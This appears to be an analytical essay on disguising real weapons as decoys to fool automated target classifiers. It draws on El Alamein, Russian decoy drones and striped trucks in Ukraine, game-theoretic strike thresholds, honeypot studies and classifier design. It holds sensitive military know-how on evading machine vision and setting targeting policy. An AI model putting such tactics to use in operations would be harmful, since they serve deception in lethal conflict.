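Ground vehicles are also easier to observe than warheads. A kill vehicle has about a minute between first detecting the objects and hitting one of them, whereas a drone can circle a vehicle, look at it from the side, or come back after dark, when a warm engine stands out. It is therefore harder for a tank than for a warhead to pass as a balloon, unless the drone's classifier ignores most of its sensor data. The closest ground equivalent to the warhead case is a launcher that has stood on hard ground for hours with its engine cold and is seen once, from so far away that it covers only a few pixels.

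Mistakes also have different consequences. A missile defence that lets through half of the nuclear warheads has failed, while an army that destroys half of its enemy's launchers may have won the battle. So even if anti-simulation defeats a missile defence, the same trick would not necessarily leave an army worse off for having a decoy class.

The advantage of being able to alter both the real object and the decoy does apply to vehicles. An adversary builds its own decoys, so it can match them to any disguise that works on a real launcher, for instance by hiding both under the same kind of cover. The launcher then no longer has to look like rubber. But a classifier trained to recognise uncovered inflatables may not dismiss a covered object. In that case the other side has to guess which objects are real, which helps the adversary less than having its launchers ignored.

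CSIS's warning about testing also applies on the ground, though tests are much cheaper there. An army can fly its own drones over a disguised launcher and check how its own software classifies it. The result is useful only to the extent that the enemy's sensors and training data resemble the army's own. The designers of the first Polaris decoys made the same kind of assumption about Soviet radars, which could not detect the decoys.

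## Whether armies have done it: from El Alamein to Ukraine

The British army passed off real guns as fakes in battle forty years before Chevaline, whose disguised warheads Britain never used in war. In October 1942 the British Eighth Army was preparing to attack German and Italian forces near El Alamein in Egypt. It could not hide that an attack was coming, because the front was only about 30 miles long, with the sea at one end and impassable ground at the other. Instead, it tried to mislead the enemy about the attack's time and place, in a deception called Operation Bertram. Geoffrey Barkas, a former film director who led the army's camouflage unit in the Middle East, ran the physical side of the operation.

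### The guns at Munassib

Most of Bertram's dummies were meant to pass for real weapons, but at the edge of the Munassib Depression the camouflage officers wanted the enemy to see through the dummies. On 15 October, about a week before the attack, they began building three and a half regiments of dummy field guns, or about 84 at full strength. At first they camouflaged the dummies as carefully as real guns. Then they let the upkeep slip a little more each day, so that anyone watching could work out that the guns were fake.

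After the battle began, soldiers replaced the dummy guns with real ones overnight, and the crews stayed motionless for a day. When Axis tanks attacked at Munassib, the guns they had taken for dummies opened fire.

The real guns needed very little disguise, because a gun that neither moves nor fires looks like a good dummy. The British had tried to convince the enemy that the guns at the site were fake, and they counted on that belief lasting after real guns replaced the dummies. Towed guns also have no engine heat to hide, unlike rocket launchers.

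A classifier that processes each image separately would have no record that the position once held fakes, so the guns could evade it only by their appearance. But a targeting system that skipped known decoy sites to save analysts' time could repeat the Axis mistake.

If the trick worked, it fooled human observers on the Axis side and the commanders who relied on them. It is hard to tell how well it worked. The tank attack is consistent with the trick having succeeded, but commanders who had never noticed the position might have attacked there too. The Royal Air Force kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from the area from 18 October, three days after work on the dummies began, so the enemy would have had to watch most of the dummies' decline from the ground. The story also comes from British accounts, including Barkas's own memoir. The disguise kept the guns out of the fighting for a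 day, and disguising a launcher would impose a similar burden on its crew.

### Tanks under truck canopies

The Eighth Army also had to bring hundreds of tanks up to the front. Archibald Wavell, an earlier commander in the Middle East, had sketched a tank under a canvas screen and asked whether it could pass for a lorry from the air. The first version of the screen, made of wood in 1941, took 12 men to lift and fell apart on its first trial. The second was canvas over a light steel frame, in two halves that two men could fit in a few minutes. British pilots found it convincing as a lorry from as low as 500 feet. The army called it the Sunshield and used 722 of them in Bertram.

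Over weeks of preparation, the army parked ordinary trucks in the forward assembly area and tanks far behind the front, all in plain view. Two nights before the attack, the tanks drove forward and took the trucks' places, and their crews put up the Sunshields before dawn. That same night, dummy tanks went into the positions the real ones had left. An enemy comparing photographs from before and after the move would have seen what looked like the same trucks and tanks in the same places.

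The designers disguised the artillery as trucks. They put a box-shaped canopy over each field gun and the two-wheeled limber that carried its ammunition, and left the wheels, which they could not easily hide, showing where a truck's wheels would be. They used 360 of these canopies.

The parked trucks mattered because they changed what an observer would expect to see. Let e be the evidence in a photograph. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a vehicle is a tank are

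$$\frac{P(\text{tank} \mid e)}{P(\text{truck} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{tank})}{P(e \mid \text{truck})} \times \frac{P(\text{tank})}{P(\text{truck})}$$

Suppose weeks of photographs have convinced an observer that any vehicle in the area is 200 times more likely to be a truck than a tank. If the observer then notices a sagging canopy, which is ten times as common on disguised tanks as on trucks, the vehicle is still 20 times more likely to be a truck. Software that reports only changes between images might also miss the tank, because replacing a truck with a tank shaped like one changes the image very little.

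German commanders misjudged the attack. After his capture, General Wilhelm von Thoma told the Eighth Army's commander that he had expected it in the south and had overestimated British strength by at least one armoured division. Georg Stumme, who was standing in for Erwin Rommel, thought it was still weeks away. But Bertram also included false radio traffic and a dummy water pipeline that advanced slowly southwards and was visibly unfinished, so the Sunshields may explain only part of the German error.

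The dates further weaken the case for the Sunshields. The tanks moved up on about 21 October, after German aircraft had been unable to reach the area for three days. German pilots could have seen the trucks, but they may never have had a chance to see the disguised tanks. Hardly anyone was in a position to detect the guns either, though Barkas wrote that they seemed undetectable until their crews threw off the canopies.

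### From the desert to a field manual

Both tricks appear in American doctrine. The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 5 Deception Means*, part of a Cold War field manual, suggests setting up salvaged or home-made decoys, letting the enemy see that they are fake, and moving real weapons in once the enemy has dismissed the position. It also suggests disguising tanks, artillery and missile transporters as large cargo trucks.

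This advice shows that an army thought the trick worth teaching, but not that any unit tried it. The manual supports several other techniques with cases from the Second World War, such as a cavalry squadron that posed as an armoured division near Metz for several weeks in 1944. It gives no such case for decoys that the enemy is meant to see through.

The trick has become harder, perhaps because of infrared sensors. According to the manual, a decoy tank may fool a pilot who flies past at low level, but people who study infrared photographs will probably recognize it as a fake unless it contains a heat source. The same photographs would expose a real tank that posed as a decoy with its engine running.

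The manual also repeats an old joke among Allied pilots about a German airfield built entirely of wood, down to the aircraft and gun positions. Photo analysts saw through it during construction, and the day after the Germans finished it, a single British bomber flew over and dropped a wooden bomb. The story may well be untrue, but a crew that did this would have revealed that the British had dismissed the site as fake, and the Germans could then have parked real aircraft there. The British at Munassib had to guess whether the enemy had dismissed their site.

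### Dummies in view, weapons out of sight

Armies more commonly show the enemy a dummy and hide the real weapon. The US Army describes displays that deliberately break the rules of camouflage so that the enemy fires at the fake while the real object, if there is one, stays concealed. Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster.

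Deceptions of this kind aim to make the enemy attack fakes, and the natural remedy is to add a decoy class to the classifier. If the classifier learns to recognise the painted outlines, the missiles can be aimed elsewhere. The hidden submarine is no better protected, because it looks nothing like paint on concrete. An adversary benefits from the decoy class only by going further, as the British did at Munassib, and putting real equipment where the enemy has learned to expect a fake.

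### Armed drones among the decoys

In Ukraine, the best-documented mixing of weapons and decoys is in the air. *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, describes a Russian plan from late 2022 to launch armed drones together with dozens of unarmed look-alikes, some stuffed with rags or foam. A person familiar with the production said one factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. The armed drones, based on the Iranian Shahed design, cost an estimated $50,000 each.

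Maurin explains that the usual decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone looks like a larger one. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, told the Associated Press that a drone appears as a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude, and that Ukrainian forces cannot identify it in flight. Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can't stop them all* reports that the decoys look and sound like armed Shaheds, so seeing or hearing one may not help much either. One soldier who shoots drones down said that his unit learns what it has hit only after it falls.

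Here the drones deceive people because the radar does not register the difference between real drones and decoys. A classifier working from the same radar track would do no better, even with a decoy class added.

A short calculation shows why the defenders shoot at everything. Let a be the share of look-alikes that carry a warhead, V the average damage from an armed drone that gets through, and c the cost of shooting one down. If every shot hits, shooting is worthwhile when

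$$aV > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > \frac{c}{V}$$

The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs $2,500, according to Maurin. If an armed drone did an average of $200,000 of damage (an invented figure), shooting a Sting at every drone would pay for itself if at least one in 80 were armed.

The real share is much higher. The Associated Press reported that more than half of the drones in late 2024 were decoys, and in February 2025 Ihnat said the split was even, according to *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025). In Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, Ihnat said about 60% were armed. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 5,131 drones in December 2025, 38% of them decoys.

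The calculation is different for expensive interceptor missiles. If a missile costs $500,000 and a drone would do only $200,000 of damage, money alone would not justify firing, even if the drone were certainly armed. A drone heading for a block of flats would do more harm than that. Interceptors are also scarce, and Russia often sends faster missiles once its drones have worn down the defences.

Cheap interceptors reduce the need to recognise decoys. Maurin prices a Russian decoy at under $10,000, so it may well cost more than the Sting interceptor that destroys it. An army with such interceptors loses little by treating every radar contact as armed, and the enemy then gains nothing by disguising an armed drone as a decoy.

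### When the decoy carries a warhead

Russia has also armed the decoys themselves. In February 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military communications specialist, published photographs of a crashed Gerbera and a warhead taken from it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads* puts such payloads at up to 5 kilograms, compared with 50 for a Shahed. In June 2026 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) still described the Gerbera as mainly a decoy, but said it could also scout or attack with a warhead of up to 2.5 kilograms.

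A new model followed. *Russia Equips Gerbera-2 Drones with 10 kg Warhead and Incendiary Fuel Tanks* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes the October version, and in November Ukrainian military intelligence published a breakdown of one with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. One of these armed drones turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in September, according to *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026).

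An armed Gerbera resembles the hypothetical launcher disguised as an inflatable, since it is a real weapon inside the body of a known decoy. Suppose Ukraine could tell Gerberas from Shaheds perfectly, perhaps through the cameras on its interceptors. If no Gerbera carried a warhead, Ukraine could let them all pass. Once some do, the inequality applies to the Gerberas alone. Because a small warhead does less damage, Russia would have to arm a larger share of them. If each armed Gerbera did $20,000 of damage on average, arming one in eight would be enough to make every Gerbera worth a $2,500 interceptor.

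But none of these reports shows that Ukraine was ignoring Gerberas, or that Russia armed them to take advantage of that. The Associated Press found that Ukraine felt it could not let anything through. A simpler explanation is that Russia was already flying the drones to Kyiv and might as well have them carry bombs. The Gerbera-2 also has a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors, which would be a strange addition if Russia expected Ukraine to leave the drone alone.

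Arming decoys makes it less safe to act on the label "decoy". Ukrinform reports that Ihnat has publicly warned that decoy drones can carry explosives. A classifier trained to dismiss Gerberas using data from 2024, when they were harmless, would now dismiss real weapons without Russia having to disguise them.

Speed may distinguish some drones from decoys. In October 2026 Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers, according to figures from Ihnat that Rushton reports. The jets reach up to 600 kilometres an hour, and radar measures speed, so a slow foam decoy cannot pass for one. If Ukraine gave slow drones a lower priority as a result, armed propeller drones might be less likely to be shot down, but this is speculation.

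### Striped trucks

A missile launcher disguised as a cargo truck, as the American manual suggests, would be in danger in Russian-held Ukraine today. Ukrainian drones hunt supply trucks on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front, so being classified as a truck now makes a vehicle a target. In late May 2026, photographs began to appear showing Russian military trucks with bold white patterns painted over nearly every surface, including the tyres.

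Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the striped paint pushes a vehicle out of distribution, meaning that it looks unlike the classifier's training data. The stripes do not imitate a harmless object. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy pointed out that designers deliberately keep military classifiers narrow so that a model trained on military buses does not start finding school buses. A strange-looking truck may therefore go unrecognised.

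Whether this saves the truck depends on what the system does next. With the American-made Hornet, one of the drones in the campaign, software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then attacks by itself. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, says that a person always authorises the strike. A person would easily recognise a striped truck, but may never look at it if the software has not flagged it. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, therefore expects the benefit, if any, to come during the automated search, in areas where few people are watching. Elsewhere, the stripes only make the truck more conspicuous.

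This is the clearest battlefield case of camouflage meant to fool a machine, but no one has published a measurement of how well it works. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute, lists what the effect would depend on, including the quality of the sensors and software and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat. Newdick adds that the pattern may barely show up on an infrared camera. Brave1 would not discuss specifics. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that human operators still fly the battlefield drones remotely, which limits the effect of confusing a classifier.

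RFE/RL suggests the patterns may already be evolving, because a swirling design appeared after the zebra stripes. This is weak evidence of an arms race, since Newdick had recorded both designs by 1 June, within days of the first photographs.

Stripes are easier to apply than a decoy disguise, because the painter doesn't need to know which harmless classes the enemy's software contains, but they will probably stop working sooner. Humphreys expects a classifier to need retraining on thousands of images of painted trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. But once the software has learned a pattern, the paint makes a truck easier to identify, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. A launcher that looks like an inflatable is better protected, because an army that trains its drones to attack everything resembling an inflatable will waste missiles on real inflatables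 again.

Russia used a similar trick on its bombers in 2023, when it laid old tyres across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on top. This is better evidence about the models than about Russia's reasons, although Newdick treats it as confirmation of why the tyres were there. Moore was speaking about AI and its training data in general, and did not report that any Ukrainian missile had missed a bomber.

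### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst and former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, gives a more detailed account of soldiers getting past a detector, in a US test. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training the detector on US Marines walking around. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the sensor undetected from about 300 metres away, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised with parts of a fir tree.

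Somersaulting probably worked as the stripes are supposed to, by showing the detector a shape it had not learned. The box and the fir tree are nearer to masquerade, since each made a man look like an ordinary object, which the detector presumably treated as background. These disguises would not have fooled a person watching the same picture, who would have been suspicious of a box that moved.

This is an anecdote about an early system with a few days of training data, and it involved people on foot, who can change shape far more easily than vehicles. A detector trained on a large and varied set of images should be much harder to beat with a cardboard box. But the Marines beat this one without access to the network's inner workings, knowing only roughly what it had trained on. That counts a little against RAND's view that an attacker would have to know too much, at least when both the disguise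 and the detector are crude.

### What Maurin saw at Pokrovsk

Among recent writers on the war in Ukraine, Maurin argues most directly for aiming deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. But he calls its effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. The admission is more credible because he develops decoys and so has a commercial interest in armies believing that machines are easy to deceive.

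He did observe people being deceived. In January 2025, his command post did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help as if he were inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, along with an unarmed third person who was apparently their prisoner.

Maurin's side knew at once from the Russians' reaction that the call had worked. A launcher's crew gets no such signal when a classifier labels the launcher a decoy or clutter, so an army could fool its enemy's software many times and still have no proof of it.

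## Whether the disguise defeats itself once it is expected

The guns at Munassib had to pass as dummies for only one day. An adversary that disguises launchers for months will probably face an army that knows about the trick, perhaps because it has captured a disguised launcher or seen a supposed decoy fire. If enough of the apparent decoys are launchers, it makes sense for that army to shoot at all of them without working out which are real.

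### How many launchers can hide

Suppose a weapon costs c and destroys its target with probability s, and destroying a real launcher is worth V to the army. If a share ρ of the decoy-looking objects are real, shooting at them pays on average when

$$\rho s V > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho > \frac{c}{sV}$$

This is the rule applied earlier to Gerbera drones, with an allowance for misses. If a weapon costs $50,000 and works 80% of the time, and a launcher is worth $2 million, the break-even share is 50,000 / 1,600,000, or 3.1%. Three disguised launchers among 100 decoys make up 2.9% of the objects, so the army is better off ignoring all 103. A fourth launcher raises the share to 3.8%, and the army is then better off shooting at all 104.

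The disguise works only while it is rare, but disguising even three launchers may matter, because an adversary with ten would have protected almost a third of them.

The army also has to discover that the share of real launchers among decoy-looking objects has risen. If it closely examines 20 of these objects when 3.1% are real, it has a 53% chance of finding no launchers. It would have to examine 95 objects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

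### What it takes to deter the disguise

Let k be the cost of disguising one launcher, and suppose a launcher is worth the same to both sides. The army shoots at every undisguised launcher and at a share a of the decoy-looking objects. An undisguised launcher then costs the adversary sV in expected losses, while a disguised one costs asV plus k. The disguise stops being worthwhile when

$$a \geq 1 - \frac{k}{sV}$$

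If k is $200,000, the right side is 87.5%, so the army has to shoot at seven out of every eight objects that look like decoys to deter the adversary from disguising real equipment as decoys. With 100 actual decoys, it would fire about 88 weapons at them, although it added the decoy class to its classifier to save all 100 weapons.

Even the remaining saving of 12 weapons is hard to keep. Once the adversary stops disguising launchers, every shot at an object that looks like a decoy is wasted. The army will be tempted to stop shooting at these objects, which would make the disguise worthwhile again. It could avoid this by committing to a strike rate in advance. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe this kind of interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower observes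 the action before responding. In war, though, the commitment would work only if the adversary could see the policy and believed it would last.

Without such a commitment, the stable outcome is a mixture. The adversary disguises just enough launchers to make 3.1% of the decoy-looking objects real, and the army shoots at 87.5% of those objects. If there are D decoys, the number of disguised launchers n satisfies n(sV − c) = Dc. The army's gains and losses on decoy-looking objects then cancel out, so its total gain from hunting L launchers is

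$$(L - n)(sV - c) = L(sV - c) - Dc$$

The right side equals what the army would gain if it had no decoy class and shot at every launcher and every decoy. With ten launchers and 100 decoys, it gains $10.5 million either way, compared with $15.5 million if it had the class and the adversary used no disguises. A successful disguise can therefore eliminate the entire saving from the decoy class.

In this game, having a "decoy" class cannot leave the army worse off than having none, as long as the army adjusts to the disguise. If it keeps trusting the "decoy" label, it can do much worse, because the adversary could disguise all ten launchers and lose none.

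### When the numbers change the result

The table changes one figure at a time.

| | Break-even share | Launchers that can hide among 100 decoys | Share of decoy-looking objects the army must strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.1% | 3 | 87.5% |
| Weapon costs $5,000 | 0.3% | 0 | 87.5% |
| Weapon costs $1 million | 62.5% | 166 | 87.5% |
| Weapon works 40% of the time | 6.3% | 6 | 75% |
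| Launcher worth $10 million | 0.6% | 0 | 97.5% |
| Disguise costs $1.2 million | 3.1% | 3 | 25% |

The price of the weapon determines how many launchers can hide, but not how often the army must shoot to deter the disguise. If the army uses $5,000 drones, ignoring 100 decoys is a mistake when even one real launcher is hidden among them. If it uses $1 million missiles, the adversary could hide more launchers than it is likely to own.

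The usefulness of the decoy class depends most on the cost of the disguise. Fabric and paint may be cheap, but if the disguise also loses a launcher $1 million worth of firing time, k rises to $1.2 million. An army can then deter the disguise by reliably striking a quarter of the decoy-looking objects, and it keeps three quarters of the saving. If k exceeds $1.6 million, the adversary has no reason to disguise a launcher even if the army never shoots at decoys.

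An imperfect disguise helps the army in the same way. If the classifier still recognised half of the disguised launchers, the army would need to strike only 75% of the objects labelled as decoys, because the adversary would get less protection for its money.

A shortage of weapons, however, raises the break-even share, because c should then be the value of whatever else the weapon could have destroyed, not its price. If that value is $800,000, the break-even share rises to 50%. An army with few missiles can therefore be right to ignore apparent decoys even when it knows that many of them are real.

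### Computers that pose as honeypots

Computer security has a close parallel. A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner sets up to record attacks. Hackers try to avoid honeypots, so an owner may be able to protect a real computer by making it look like a honeypot.

*A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) models an owner who can disguise real computers as honeypots and honeypots as real computers. The hacker sees only how each machine looks. According to the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, disguises are free in this model, and no equilibrium has appearances that fully reveal the truth, because the owner never wants to reveal it. In some equilibria all machines look alike, and in others appearances reveal part of the truth. The survey also describes a later model by Çeker and colleagues in which disguises cost money. Honest appearances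 then become stable under some conditions, just as a disguise for a launcher may be too expensive to be worth using.

In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) rebuilt the game with parameters adapted from Carroll and Grosu. The hacker gains 15 points by breaking into a real computer and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot, so attacking at random gains points on average only if more than 22/37 of the machines, or about 60%, are real. The same calculation gives a threshold of 3.1% for launchers. The threshold is higher for computers because the hacker loses more by attacking a honeypot than he gains from a real computer, while a wasted weapon is worth little compared with a launcher. Real computers hidden among honeypots can therefore make up a much larger share of the total than launchers hidden among decoys.

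Near the break-even share, a small change has a large effect on the owner. When the share rises past 60%, the hacker switches from leaving every machine alone to attacking all of them, and the owner's result falls from about 0.6 points per machine to about −4. The hacker's own result hardly changes, so Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious hacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one. An army at war usually wants to hurt its enemy, so an adversary with three launchers among 100 decoys would be unwise to rely on the army holding its fire.

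Pawlick and Zhu then gave the hacker a detector that caught 80% of disguises but also falsely flagged half of the honest machines. When half the machines were real, the detector lowered the owner's result from 0.5 to about −2. But when 60% to 70% were real, it helped both sides, because the hacker spared some machines instead of attacking them all. A classifier with an imperfect decoy class might similarly save an attacking army some weapons and its enemy some launchers.

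Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) developed the idea further in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. Their survey reports that detectors encourage honest behaviour when they favour catching deception over avoiding false alarms. These results are calculations, not observations of hackers. The 2015 model also assumes that both sides know the share of real machines and the detector's error rates, figures that two armies would have to guess.

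A more recent model, in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), leaves out the disguise of real machines by fixing in advance the signal they give off. But it studies fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's average behaviour so far. Two armies would probably arrive at a mixture by a process closer to this than to solving equations.

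### Fake honeypots on the open internet

*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed planting signs of a honeypot on ordinary computers, such as traces of monitoring software or suspiciously few files. In its example, a hacker needs about half an hour to find and break into a computer. A hacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the computer is a honeypot does better to leave if more than about 18 minutes of work remain.

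As with launchers, the disguise depends on being uncommon. Rowe and colleagues calculated that if 10% of machines were fake honeypots (real machines made to look like honeypots), a hacker should check for them only if the check took less than 0.43 minutes, which they considered unlikely. If half or more were fake, checking would become worthwhile. They also expected that hackers who learned to ignore the signs of a honeypot would enter more real ones.

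The owner has to make the signs noticeable without making it obvious that someone planted them. Rowe and colleagues asked 14 students and staff to tell genuine texts from doctored ones. They were right 64% of the time for technical passages but only 54% for lists of files, little better than guessing.

They also connected a small network of real honeypots to the internet and gradually made it more obvious that the machines were honeypots. Over 46 weeks, attacks generally became fewer and less varied. The signs may have scared hackers away, but attacks may also have declined because new machines attract attention and these were no longer new. The trial had no comparable network without the signs, so it could not separate these explanations. It also used real honeypots, so it did not test whether the disguise protects a working computer. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* suggests that a working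 computer may also gain protection if its owner installs it where hackers have already found a honeypot, which resembles what the British did at Munassib.

Hackers are also easier to discourage than armies. Rowe and colleagues assume that most hackers value all computers equally and lose only time by moving on to another. An army looking for ten launchers can't find them elsewhere. Planting a few files takes almost no effort and leaves the computer working, whereas a disguise may keep a launcher from firing.

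### Caterpillars among twigs

Experiments with animals can show how a real observer responds as it meets more and more disguised targets. The experiment described earlier, from *Masquerade*, showed that chicks mistook twig-like caterpillars for twigs rather than overlooking them. This led the researchers to predict that caterpillars would be safer where there were more twigs, according to the University of Glasgow's *Why nature's way of avoiding detection is smarter than first appears*.

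*Density-dependent predation influences the evolution and behavior of masquerading prey* (Skelhorn, Rowland and colleagues, 2011) found that caterpillars benefited less from looking like twigs as they became more common relative to twigs. The chicks that preyed on them presumably did not calculate when attacking twig-like objects became worthwhile, so an army might also start attacking apparent decoys without a formal policy, just because some had turned out to be real. The study also found that the caterpillars choose where to settle in ways that exploit this effect, and that this probably limits their other opportunities. A launcher that has to stay near decoys would also have fewer places to fire from.

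Other experiments show that the surroundings also matter. Skelhorn and Ruxton, in *Context-dependent misclassification of masquerading prey*, found that the disguise protected caterpillars better in settings where the chicks had met twigs before. Their *Viewing distance affects how the presence of inedible models influence the benefit of masquerade* reports that chicks were also more likely to be fooled by a caterpillar on its own than by one they could see next to real twigs. This is a problem for a launcher crew, whose side needs many decoys to keep the share of real launchers low, because a decoy in the same picture gives the enemy something to compare the launcher with.

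Using several disguises can keep each one rare. Skelhorn and Ruxton's *Mimicking multiple models* describes a moth whose caterpillars appear to copy more than one kind of twig. Similarly, an adversary with 100 inflatable tanks and 100 inflatable radars could hide about three real vehicles among each type, if the costs and values were the same.

A simulation of Batesian mimicry, a related kind of disguise in which a harmless animal resembles one that predators have reason to avoid, casts some doubt on the importance of shares. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* found that protection depended on the absolute number of animals being copied (the models), not on the ratio of mimics to models. Many experiments had kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics also meant removing models. However, the simulated predator chooses which prey to include in its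 diet, while the army in the launcher game decides about each object separately and is assumed to have enough weapons for all of them.

The animal evidence shows more about how a disguise works at first than about how it works against an opponent who expects it. *Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components* reports a field experiment with artificial leaf-like insects, conducted where the birds had no experience of such prey to limit the effects of learning. The comparison with animals is also limited because an army that shoots at a decoy may lose an expensive missile, while a chick that pecks a twig loses very little.

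### Learning from not being attacked

The side that uses the disguise can learn too. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) studied CAPS, an American system that used a secret profile to pick airline passengers for a thorough search. Passengers could tell whether the system had picked them. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless flights, find one who repeatedly went unpicked, and use that person in the attack.

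Chakrabarti and Strauss compared CAPS with random selection, allowing each system to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. CAPS chose 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that a thorough search would catch 75% of attackers and an ordinary check 25%. If C is the chance that the profile picks the attacker, then

$$P(\text{caught}) = 0.75\,(0.02 + C) + 0.25\,(0.98 - C) = 0.26 + 0.5\,C$$

Random selection catches 29%, so CAPS is better only if C is above 6%. If the group has found someone the profile never picks, C is zero and CAPS catches 26%. In the computer simulation, CAPS became worse than random selection once the group required someone to complete four trips without being picked. This held for the range of profiles tested, although the real distribution of scores was secret and the catch rates had to be invented.

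A decoy class works like such a profile in reverse, because it selects objects that need no further attention. An adversary could put its disguise on a worthless truck and see whether the army attacks it. Random checks of dismissed objects would leave no disguise completely safe, but a few checks change the odds only slightly. In the CAPS example, the 2% chosen at random add one percentage point to the chance of catching someone who has learned to avoid the profile.

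Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, argued that probing can also discourage an attacker. They imagined a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The system has a 60% chance of selecting this person for a thorough search, which the plot would survive 15% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary check. Without a trial run, the terrorist attacks and succeeds with probability

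$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.41$$

A terrorist who makes a trial run attacks only if not searched on that run, so the overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%.

The example depends on the group having only one person to send. If it had two members and the system judged them independently, probing would raise the chance of success to 51%, though Martonosi and Barnett say probing can backfire on groups too. They question whether terrorist groups are large enough, or their members' scores independent enough, for the Carnival Booth method to work reliably. An adversary can try several disguises, but a classifier that recognises one rubber-like cover may well recognise the next. Discouraging a launcher crew from using a disguise also achieves less than discouraging a terrorist, because the crew stays in the war.

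Passengers know whether someone has searched them, but a launcher may survive because no drone came near it. Suppose a crew starts with even odds that its disguise works, and that an army never attacks a launcher whose disguise works. If the disguise doesn't work, the army attacks with probability q on any given day. After n quiet days, the probability that the disguise works is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-q)^n}$$

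Ten quiet days raise the crew's confidence from 50% to 97% if q is 30%, but only to 63% if q is 5%. The crew therefore learns much more from the same quiet period on a heavily watched front than in a place drones seldom visit. If the army also shoots at some objects it believes to be decoys, the crew learns more slowly, because an attack no longer proves that the disguise has failed.

An army that has seen through the disguise could also hide this by leaving the launchers alone until the adversary has disguised more of them, then strike them all at once. The survey by Pawlick and colleagues describes a similar result in a model by Horák and colleagues, where a network's owner does best to let an intruder stay and gather information for as long as the intruder feels undetected. But a disguised launcher can come out and fire while the army waits, so waiting may do the army more harm than good.

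## How designers can guard a reject class, and what each safeguard costs

When a drone misclassifies a launcher as a decoy, most of the harm comes from the rule that drones should ignore anything labeled a decoy. If the drone stored the launcher's position and came back after dark, the same error might delay the army by only a few hours. Designers can therefore do a lot to protect a reject class without making the classifier more accurate.

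### Different actions for different labels

If a classifier has separate outputs for "decoy", "unknown" and "background", the system can respond to each differently, whereas a single reject label allows only one response.

| Output | What it means | Action | Cost of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Nothing there resembles a vehicle | Drop the detection | Well-hidden launchers escape |
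| Decoy | The object closely matches a known fake | Keep its position and check it now and then | Some drone time |
| Unknown | The object resembles a vehicle but fits no label well | Look again, then ask a person | More drone time and an analyst's attention |

A second look at a disguised launcher has to use a different angle, sensor or time of day, because the disguise will still be in place when the drone returns.

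Miller and colleagues point out that many security problems are closer to authentication than to classification. A good fingerprint lock rejects a stranger's print even if it is closer to the owner's than to anyone else's. In a target classifier, being ignored is the privilege to protect, so the system should dismiss an object only if it closely matches a known decoy. If the object merely looks more like a decoy than a launcher, the system should label it "unknown". This stops careless disguises, but a launcher disguised well enough to closely match a known decoy would still be dismissed.

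Whether a second look is worth its price depends on p, the probability that the object is a real launcher. Suppose the look costs t and always reveals the truth. As before, a weapon costs c and works with probability s, and a launcher is worth V. Looking again beats both dropping the object and shooting at it straight away when

$$\frac{t}{sV - c} < p < 1 - \frac{t}{c}$$

With the earlier figures of $50,000, 80% and $2 million, a $2,000 second look is the best choice for any object with between a 0.13% and a 96% chance of being real. That range includes the break-even share of 3.1%. But if the disguise survives half of the second looks, and the army ignores whatever passes, the range shrinks to between 0.26% and 5.8%. Above 5.8%, the army does better to shoot without a second look, which might miss the disguise again.

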